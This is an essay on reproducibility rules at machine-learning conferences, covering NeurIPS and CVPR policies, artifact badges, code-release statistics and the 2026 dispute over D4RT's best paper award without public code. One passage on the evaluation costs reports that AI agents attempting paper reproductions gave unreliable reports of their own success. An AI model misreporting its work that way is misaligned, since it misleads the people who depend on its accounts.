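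However, NeurIPS accepts instructions for constructing a dataset in place of the data. OpenAI's few sentences about how it selected CLIP's training data might have qualified, but Meta's researchers could test their interpretation of that description only by training models. A reviewer with a few hours per paper can't do that, so the standard is probably hard to enforce where it matters most.

Limits on file size also favour code over weights. NeurIPS lets authors attach up to 100 megabytes of supplementary files. The main DeiT model has 86 million weights, which take up about 344 megabytes at four bytes each, so they won't fit.

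NeurIPS wants the code to include both training and evaluation, and ideally to run as it is. If it doesn't run, the authors must explain why. Acceptable reasons include needing special hardware or a paid or closed software library, as long as the library doesn't contain the method that the paper presents as new. These reasons don't justify withholding the code. Haibe-Kains and colleagues took the same view in the mammography dispute when they asked Google to publish its code even if it wouldn't work elsewhere.

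The conference's separate track for evaluations and datasets is much stricter. NeurIPS requires that reviewers can open a new dataset from the day of submission without contacting the authors. Code is required if the paper's main contribution is something that others will run, such as a benchmark or a program that generates data. Papers that break these rules face rejection without review. If an accepted paper's dataset isn't public by the camera-ready deadline, NeurIPS (2026) may remove the paper from the conference and the proceedings.

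This track also has sensible answers to two common objections to releasing data:

- Authors may worry that other groups will train on their test data. They can keep part of it secret, but the public part has to be the paper's main contribution.
- Some data, such as medical scans, are too sensitive to put online for anyone to download. Authors can require users to obtain credentials first, if a large section of the public can get them quickly and the arrangement will last for many years. NeurIPS doesn't allow authors to use credentials to restrict data for other reasons, and may reject a paper that does.

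A hospital could meet the second condition with images like those in the mammography study, but a company that wanted to approve each user and impose its own contract probably could not.

ICML encourages but does not require authors to submit code, and it considers "easy availability of code" when deciding which papers to accept. How much this helps a paper presumably depends on the reviewer, and a strong company paper can still be accepted without code. ICLR has encouraged authors to add a short reproducibility statement, which points readers to the relevant details and doesn't count towards the page limit.

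### The 2019 programme at NeurIPS

The NeurIPS checklist grew out of an experimental reproducibility programme that the conference ran in 2019, which Joelle Pineau and colleagues later described in a report. The programme had three parts: a policy under which authors were expected, but not required, to provide code for accepted papers, a reproducibility checklist for submissions, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. When NeurIPS (2021) introduced its current type of checklist, it took some of the questions word for word from the earlier one.

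Pineau and colleagues reported that the share of accepted papers with a link to code rose from just under half in 2018 to nearly three quarters in 2019. This large rise under a policy without a penalty is evidence that many authors were willing to share code and only needed a push, although some of it may have happened anyway, since the comparison covers only two years at one conference. The remaining quarter is more relevant to closed results, because authors whose employers told them to keep their code private are unlikely to respond to encouragement.

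### The 2024 motion on comparisons with closed results

Withholding code also makes review harder for other authors. Suppose a company's bird recognition model scores 90% after training on private photographs, and a doctoral student submits a paper on a method that scores 87% after training on public ones. A reviewer asks how the company's method would score if it were trained on the same public photographs. Without the code, the student would have to rebuild the method from the company's paper, which might take weeks.

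PAMI-TC's members approved a motion at CVPR 2024 to limit such demands. PAMI-TC lists 15 proposers, starting with Andrea Tagliasacchi of Simon Fraser University and the University of Toronto. Fourteen gave university affiliations, and the other, Eric Brachmann, was at Niantic, the company known for Pokémon Go.

The motion leaves reviewers free to *ask* for a comparison with published work that has no public code, data or pretrained models. But a reviewer who wants to hold a missing comparison against the paper should justify this if the authors would have had to re-implement the method. There are two exceptions:

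- The closed method is only a small change to one that already has public code.
- Researchers in that subfield commonly re-implement methods from their descriptions.

In all cases, the publication or its code must have been available "sufficiently ahead" of the submission deadline, which the motion doesn't define further. CVPR 2027 generally treats work made public on or after 15 September 2026 as contemporaneous, which gives authors about two months. Reviewers shouldn't reject a paper solely because such work reports similar results, but authors should still compare against it where reasonably feasible.

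CVPR added the motion to its instructions for reviewers in 2025, and ECCV adopted the same rule for 2026, "in alignment with CVPR and ICCV". A 2014 vote had less effect. Members strongly recommended that CVPR publish the anonymous reviews of accepted papers, but CVPR told authors in 2026 that it would never make reviews public.

Under the rule, the student does not have to rebuild the company's model. A reviewer can still ask the student to include the published 90% in the table if both groups used the same public test, because copying a number requires no new code. The rule therefore helps most when the company tested its model on private data, or when a fair comparison would mean training both methods on the same photographs.

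CVPR forbids reviewers from demanding tests on datasets that their creators have withdrawn, such as the face collection MS-Celeb-1M, whatever the reason. The policy is less strict about closed methods, where a good enough reason allows such a demand.

The motion may also give companies more reason to release their code if they want other researchers to compare new work with their models. But companies that would rather avoid close comparison can keep their code private and expect fewer attempts to rebuild it, so exaggerated claims might last longer. CVPR keeps its reviews confidential, so it is hard to tell which effect is larger, or even how often reviewers follow the rule.

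### How many authors release their code

Paper Digest, a website that summarises research papers, lists about 1,000 papers from CVPR 2026 with a public link to code, data or a demonstration, roughly 25% of those accepted. The site extracts the links from the papers, so it can miss some releases. Authors may put the link only on a project web page, or publish the code after submitting the final version of the paper. The software may also fail to recognise a link split by a line break.

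The figure can also be too high in one respect, because it includes papers that link only to a dataset or a demonstration.

The undercount seems to be the bigger problem. Hicsonmez and colleagues found likely code links in 68% of CVPR 2025 papers, and 44% still counted as having public code after they discarded links that didn't lead to any. Sharing can hardly have fallen to 25% in one year, so most of the gap must come from the different methods. If 44% of papers also had public code in 2026, Paper Digest missed at least 800 of about 1,800.

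The older figure of three quarters for NeurIPS 2019 is more comparable to CVPR's 68% than to its 44%, because Pineau and colleagues counted links. Some of the CVPR links that didn't lead to code presumably pointed to repositories that authors had never filled or had since moved. Even when code exists, it may not work, as Wang and colleagues found with well-regarded ICML papers.

These figures don't measure broken promises, because they don't separate authors who said they would release code from those who never offered to. Measuring broken promises directly would take fairly little work. Someone could search accepted papers for sentences such as "we will release our code", check for the code when the conference opens, and check again a year later. Sorting the results by affiliation would show whether companies keep these promises less often than universities do.

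CVPR may already have a better source in its 2025 submission forms, which asked authors with proprietary code to say so. If enough of them did, the forms would show how many papers had closed code because an employer owned it, rather than because the authors never got around to tidying it up. The two groups need different remedies. An author short of time might respond to a reminder or help with packaging, whereas an author whose employer has refused permission needs an argument to take back to the company.

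### Committees that run the code

Conferences on programming languages, software engineering and computer systems often check code as well as encourage its release. The *Call for Artifacts* from ECOOP, a European programming conference, invites authors to submit tools, datasets and models because they can be "crucial and detailed evidence" for the quality of a paper's results.

Once a paper is accepted, its authors typically choose whether to take part. A separate committee, often made up largely of doctoral students and recent graduates, follows the authors' instructions and runs the programs. Committee members can usually ask the authors for help if something breaks. If the evaluation succeeds, the paper gets one or more badges on its first page. The outcome normally has no effect on whether the conference accepts the paper.

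Many of these conferences use the badges of the Association for Computing Machinery:

| Badge | What it certifies |
|---|---|
| Artifacts Available | The authors have placed the artefacts in a permanent public archive |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | The artefacts are complete and documented, and they run |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | They are also good enough for others to build on |
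| Results Reproduced | Another team obtained the main results, partly with the authors' artefacts |
| Results Replicated | Another team obtained the main results without the authors' artefacts |

Because "available" and "evaluated" are separate badges, authors can earn the second without releasing anything, which could be useful for company papers. A company could let two committee members run its model on its private test images under a confidentiality agreement, and earn a badge confirming that the score is genuine. Readers would still be unable to build on the model or test it on their own images, but they would know that someone outside the company had seen it work, an assurance they lack for most closed results now.

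### What this would cost at CVPR

CVPR accepted 4,089 papers in 2026, far more than a typical programming conference. If two evaluators each spent eight hours on every paper, the work would take about 65,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for 38 people.

Checking every accepted paper would take much less unpaid labour than CVPR already uses for reviewing. If a review takes four hours, three reviews of each of the 16,092 submissions took about 193,000 hours, so the checks would add about a third to that. With two papers per evaluator, CVPR would need roughly one evaluator for every six reviewers it had in 2026. The evaluators would have about three months, since CVPR sent out decisions on 20 February and the papers went online two weeks before the June conference.

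The cost of processing depends on what the evaluators check. Running a finished model on its test data might take ten GPU-hours, or $20 per paper at $2 an hour, and about $82,000 for the whole conference. Retraining each model once on four GPUs for a week would cost $1,344 per paper and $5.5 million in total. Even that total leaves out the few very large models. A committee could realistically confirm scores for most papers, but it could not routinely check whether retraining reproduces a method's gains.

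Checking only some papers would take much less work. Limiting checks to papers with public code would leave about 1,800 eligible, at the 2025 rate of 44%. Checking only the 141 orals would take about 2,300 hours. Checking only the 74 award candidates would take under 1,200 hours, less than one person's working year.

AI agents could do part of the job. At the $12 per attempt that Salunkhe and colleagues reported, one attempt for each CVPR paper would cost around $49,000. Their agents' reports of success were unreliable, so an agent could install the code, run it and record what happened, and a person could examine the log before awarding or refusing a badge. This would be a small step from CVPR's decision to use approved language models at several stages of reviewing in 2027.

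The harder problem is that badges are voluntary. Authors with tidy, public code would apply, but a company that keeps its code private could skip the badge and still publish at CVPR. CVPR's 2026 badges for efficient use of compute had the same weakness. A badge would put more pressure on companies if it were required for something they wanted, such as eligibility for a prize.

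## The 2026 dispute over awards for papers without public code

After CVPR 2026, some researchers proposed making public release a condition for awards. Andrea Tagliasacchi, who had led the 2024 motion on comparisons with closed results, wanted to limit the best paper award to papers with public source code and model weights. D4RT, which had just won the award, would not have qualified.

### The awards and the objections

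CVPR (2026) announced the awards on 5 June at its opening ceremony. The committee honoured five papers.

| Paper | Honour | What it presents | Authors' affiliations |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RT | Best paper | Recovers 3D shape and motion from video | Google DeepMind, University College London, Oxford |
| TRELLIS.2 | Best student paper | Generates 3D objects | Microsoft Research, Microsoft AI, Tsinghua, University of Science and Technology of China |
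| NitroGen | Honourable mention, best paper | Plays more than 1,000 video games | NVIDIA, Stanford, Caltech, Chicago, Texas at Austin |
| SAM 3D | Honourable mention, best paper | Reconstructs 3D objects from one picture | Meta |
| ChordEdit | Honourable mention, best student paper | Edits images in a single step | Guangdong University of Technology, Huizhou, Shenzhen, Peking |

Four of the five honoured papers have a company author. If companies contribute to 35% of accepted papers, a random choice of five would include four or more company papers about 5% of the time. This fits the earlier evidence that companies do better near the top, but five papers are too few to show much on their own.

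Company papers are not always closed. D4RT's code and weights were still not public in November 2026, according to *FastD4RT* (Bi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which set out to make the model faster and had to use someone else's copy. But Microsoft, NVIDIA and Meta appear to have released code and weights for their three papers, and NitroGen has the word "open" in its title. ChordEdit makes existing image generators do something new without further training, so it had no weights or training data of its own to publish.

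Critics of the award, including the researcher who posted on backlist, objected to D4RT in particular. On 6 June the winners presented their papers at PAMI-TC's open meeting.

Kosta Derpanis of York University, who co-proposed the 2024 motion, likewise wanted best papers to come with code and weights. Ani Kembhavi wanted the training data as well. Other suggestions were to create a separate award for academic work, or to keep judging papers on their ideas alone so that companies would go on publishing.

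It is unclear whether PAMI-TC's members have voted on Tagliasacchi's proposal. The committee's list of approved motions doesn't include it, but the latest entries are from CVPR 2024. The changes CVPR announced for authors in 2027 don't concern eligibility for awards. The organisers could still add a condition before the next conference, in Seattle in June 2027, but authors who submitted in November would face a rule they hadn't known about.

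Members have voted on award rules before. The Longuet-Higgins Prize goes to a CVPR paper from ten years earlier, but in 2018 members relaxed the rules so that the awards committee could choose a paper from 11 years earlier that it had overlooked.

The 2024 motion also suggests that many members dislike closed results. According to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2024 Voting Results* (2024), the first motion that year, evidently this one, passed by 1,149 votes to 111. But that motion only protected authors from unreasonable demands. A rule that could deny someone a prize would probably divide members more. At the same conference, members rejected a proposal to make authors' replies to reviewers text-only, by 768 votes to 479.

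### How D4RT works

D4RT takes an ordinary video and works out where everything in it is in three dimensions and how it moves. Many earlier systems used a separate model or component for each part of this task. D4RT, which Zhang, Le Moing and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Efficiently Reconstructing Dynamic Scenes One D4RT at a Time*, uses a single network that handles one kind of query.

The network has two parts. A large encoder processes the whole video once and summarises it as a set of numbers. A much smaller decoder then answers queries about that summary. Each query has the form (*u*, *v*, *t*<sub>src</sub>, *t*<sub>tgt</sub>, *t*<sub>cam</sub>):

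- *u* and *v* mark a point in a frame, and *t*<sub>src</sub> gives the number of that frame.
- *t*<sub>tgt</sub> is the moment at which the user wants to know where the point is.
- *t*<sub>cam</sub> is the frame whose camera position the answer is measured from.

A user could mark the heron's beak in frame 5 and ask where it is in frame 30, relative to the camera's position in frame 1. The decoder returns a 3D position. Repeating the query for every frame traces the beak's path. Querying every pixel in a frame, using that frame's time and camera position, gives a depth map, which records how far away everything is.

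D4RT can use the same queries to work out how the camera moved. It locates a grid of points relative to each of two camera positions, then calculates the rotation and shift that turn one set of positions into the other. It can also calculate the camera's focal length as *f* = *p*<sub>z</sub>(*u* − 0.5)/*p*<sub>x</sub>, where *p*<sub>z</sub> is a point's distance ahead, *p*<sub>x</sub> is its distance to the side, and *u* is how far across the picture it appears. If a point three quarters of the way across (*u* = 0.75) is 4 metres ahead and 1 metre to the right, *f* is 4 × 0.25 / 1 = 1, so the focal length equals the width of the picture. D4RT takes the median of many such estimates.

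Because the decoder handles each query separately, it can process many at once and skip any that aren't needed. On one GPU, D4RT could follow 550 points through a video at 60 frames per second, while the earlier system SpatialTrackerV2 could follow 29 points at that speed. To track every pixel, D4RT starts new tracks only from pixels that no earlier track has passed through, which reduces the computation by a further factor of 5 to 15.

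D4RT was also the most accurate method on most of the paper's tests, but SpatialTrackerV2 tracked points slightly better on one of three sets of real videos when neither system was given the camera's settings.

### What the paper discloses

The preprint of *Efficiently Reconstructing Dynamic Scenes One D4RT at a Time* (Zhang et al., 2026) and its supplement describe the method in some detail.

| | Disclosed | Missing |
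|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A 40-layer encoder with 1 billion parameters and an 8-layer decoder with 144 million | The official code |
| Training | 500,000 steps on 48-frame clips, with the learning rate, the weight of each error term and the random changes to the videos | The training code and the final weights |
| Data | 11 public datasets by name in the preprint | The names and contents of the internal datasets, and how much each dataset contributed |
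| Compute | 64 of Google's TPU chips for just over two days | The compute for earlier experiments |
| Evaluation | The tests and scores | The evaluation code |

The supplement includes settings of the kind missing from Google's mammography paper. For instance, 30% of the training queries come from near object edges or the boundaries between moving and still areas. Without this preference, a tracking score on one test fell from 0.225 to 0.168. Anyone who rebuilt the model from the main text alone would know that some regions got extra queries, but not which ones.

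Computing power is not a serious obstacle to a rebuild. The final training run took about 3,100 chip-hours, or roughly $6,200 at $2 an hour, which many university groups could afford, though a rebuild would also need several trial runs. The encoder also needs good starting weights. Zhang and colleagues used weights already trained on video by a method called VideoMAE. When a smaller version of the model started from random weights instead, its depth error rose from 0.302 to 0.738.

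The internal data are harder to replace, but the supplement gives some idea of how much they matter. Zhang and colleagues trained D4RT once on 14 public datasets and once with their internal datasets added. The table shows some of the results. *Sintel* is an animated film, and the tracking scores come from three sets of real videos.

| Test | Public data only | Public and internal data |
|---|---|---|
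| Camera position error, Sintel (lower is better) | 0.077 | 0.080 |
| Depth error, Sintel (lower is better) | 0.198 | 0.150 |
| 3D point error, Sintel (lower is better) | 1.098 | 0.909 |
| Tracking score, DriveTrack (higher is better) | 0.306 | 0.309 |
| Tracking score, ADT (higher is better) | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| Tracking score, PStudio (higher is better) | 0.284 | 0.329 |

Training on the internal data made almost no difference to D4RT's estimates of camera position or its tracking in driving videos. Without that data, however, its depth error on *Sintel* was about a third higher, and it fell behind two rivals that it otherwise beat. Zhang and colleagues conclude that D4RT's performance is mainly due to its design rather than proprietary data, and their results mostly support this. Outsiders would want this comparison for any model trained on private data, but they cannot check these numbers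 themselves.

The preprint gives the rival method π³ a 3D point error of 1.139 on *Sintel*, but the supplement gives it 1.375, which is the preprint's figure for SpatialTrackerV2. The researchers may have changed the test between versions, or someone may have copied a number into the wrong row. D4RT scores better than π³ either way, but with the evaluation code a reader could find out which figure is right.

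### Attempts to rebuild D4RT

Several groups have tried to recreate D4RT. Besides the unfinished package on PyPI, GitHub hosts a partial replication that uses public datasets and the encoder of an earlier model, VGGT. A third group trained its own version for *Tracking Any Point with Agentic Visual Reasoning* (2026), a paper about a new tracking dataset. The group trained it on eight public datasets for 200,000 steps, compared with Google's 500,000.

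The most complete attempt seems to be OpenD4RT, which *ReLift* (2026) credits to the RHOS Team in its reference list. Bi and colleagues describe it as a reproduction of the full architecture and training recipe, and its weights are public. They ran their own version of D4RT with these weights and got far lower scores than Google had reported. On the driving videos, with the camera's settings unknown, the tracking score was 1.2%, against 25.7% in Google's paper.

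The community weights may not account for most of that gap. The rebuilt model judged a point's visibility correctly 83% of the time, not far below Google's 87.5%, so it had clearly learned something. In another group's tests, reported in *MoGe-4D* (2026), OpenD4RT also beat three other tracking models, St4RTrack, Any4D and TraceAnything, on five of six datasets.

The testing procedure could be part of the explanation. D4RT was trained on short clips, so a long video has to be cut into overlapping segments. Bi and colleagues note that Google's paper doesn't specify how to carry a track from one segment to the next, so they had to devise their own method. They may also have measured distances differently from Google. With Google's evaluation code, researchers could probably settle the question quickly, and with its weights they could test how well the original model performs.

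For now, outsiders have good evidence that the query design works, but they haven't confirmed the scores that helped D4RT win. Anyone comparing a new method with D4RT has to copy Google's published scores or use a rebuilt model such as OpenD4RT, which may not be as good as the original.

### Requiring code and weights

Under Tagliasacchi's proposal, a company that refused to release its code could still present its paper at CVPR and would lose only the chance of a prize. The proposal is therefore much less likely than a general rule to drive companies away. Thousands of doctoral students also learn from best paper awards what good work looks like, so it seems reasonable to ask more of the winner than of the other 4,088 accepted papers.

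The rule would have excluded D4RT from the 2026 awards, but apparently none of the other four papers. It is therefore not an attack on company research, and it might not have reduced the companies' share of the prizes. Both honourable mentions for best paper went to company papers, so if the committee had promoted one of them, the award would have passed from Google to NVIDIA or Meta.

The rule should cover only weights that the authors trained, because ChordEdit has no weights of its own, and neither does a paper that proves a theorem. The rule would also need a definition of "code", which could mean the few files needed to run a finished model or the whole training program. As with the bird model, outsiders would need the training program to check whether D4RT's advantage holds in a second training run.

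Researchers would have enough time to comply. In 2026, 15 weeks passed between CVPR's decisions on papers and the awards ceremony. The organisers could tell everyone with an oral paper to publish their code and weights by a certain date to stay in the running, without revealing which papers were candidates for a prize.

The main drawback of the rule is that the prize might go to a less important paper. If the committee thought D4RT was clearly the best work of the year but DeepMind chose not to release the weights, the committee would have to give the award to its second choice, and everyone would know it. Supporters can reply that a paper nobody can check shouldn't count as the best, but this is a judgement about what the prize is for, and the evidence on reproducibility can't settle it.

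### Requiring the training data as well

D4RT's results illustrate a good argument for Kembhavi's stricter version. The internal data cut the depth error on *Sintel* by about a quarter, so understanding that result requires knowing what the data contained and whether they overlap with the test videos.

But this requirement would probably exclude much more company work. NitroGen was trained on 40,000 hours of gameplay videos. If players recorded those videos, NVIDIA may only be allowed to publish links to them, as LAION did with pictures. SAM 3D and TRELLIS.2 would each need a similar check of who owns their training data. ChordEdit would pass easily because it involved no training, even if the generators it builds on were trained on private pictures. So a rule about data could reward authors for using a closed model instead of training an open one.

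One compromise is to accept a version of the model trained only on public data. Google has already trained such a version of D4RT for the supplement. If it released those weights along with the code, outsiders could check the design and most of the claims about it without access to Google's internal videos. Google could keep its best model private, and the award could be based on the public model's results. This wouldn't work for papers whose main contribution is a huge private dataset, but CVPR already tells reviewers not to count a dataset as a contribution if its authors won't release it.

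### A separate academic award

ChordEdit is the best argument for a separate prize. The Chinese technology news outlet Leiphone reported in *CVPR 开幕式* (2026) that ChordEdit's first author and corresponding author were both undergraduates at Guangdong University of Technology, and that the team was still running experiments on old Titan graphics cards. Leiphone presents this as proof that a clever idea can overcome a lack of computing power.

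The students' choice of problem helped them a great deal. Their method needs no training and edits a picture in one step, so it can run on an old graphics card. They could hardly have trained NitroGen on one. ChordEdit also relies on image generators that someone else trained, presumably at considerable expense. Its success shows that a small team can win an honour at CVPR, but not that small teams have an equal chance across the field. An academic award would give more such teams some recognition. The existing student prize isn't limited to academic teams, since the 2026 winning paper had authors from two parts of Microsoft.

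Deciding which papers qualify would be difficult, however. ChordEdit would be the only eligible paper of the five if a single company author disqualified a paper. If one university author were enough to qualify, D4RT could win the academic prize too. One of D4RT's authors did the work as an intern at DeepMind, and a strict rule would penalise students for taking such internships.

More importantly, a separate award would not make results any easier to check. D4RT would still have won the main prize without releasing its code, and a university team could win the academic prize without releasing theirs. The proposal addresses unequal resources, which is a real but separate problem. If that is the aim, a prize for work done with little compute would be fairer than one based on affiliation, and CVPR's 2026 compute awards are already a step towards that.

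### Judging ideas alone

The opposing view is that a best paper award honours an idea, and that D4RT shared its idea openly. The paper explained its query design clearly enough for several groups to start rebuilding it within months. *Flow4RT* (Qian, Wu and Cremers, 2026) lists two other systems, UniQuery4R and Point4D, that also decode a scene one point at a time. DeepMind could have kept the method secret, as it reportedly does with some other work, and the field would have been worse off. On this view, critics are punishing DeepMind for publishing work they should be grateful to have.

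CVPR's announcement called D4RT's training and inference "remarkably efficient". The model's running speed can also be checked without Google's weights, because an untrained copy of a network runs as fast as a trained one of the same design. Bi and colleagues, working without Google's code, timed their version and found that it spent almost all its time on the decoder when producing depth maps, because it had to answer a query for every pixel. They made it about six times faster on such tasks by querying fewer points and filling in the rest.

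Still, the committee probably did not judge the idea alone. Zhang and colleagues present D4RT as faster and more accurate than earlier methods, and four pages of tables support that claim. The same design would probably not have won if it had finished third in every table, so it matters whether anyone else can reproduce the scores.

The fear that companies would stop publishing also looks exaggerated, because the proposed condition would apply only to prizes. Three of the four honoured company papers seem to have met it without being required to.

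A committee could also wait to see which ideas last before rewarding them, as the Longuet-Higgins Prize does. In 2026 it went to two papers from 2016, according to Leiphone. One introduced ResNet, a way to train much deeper networks, and the other introduced YOLO, a fast method for finding objects in pictures. Other researchers have used both ideas for ten years, so nobody needs the original files to know that they work. But a doctoral student deciding now whether to build on D4RT cannot wait ten years.
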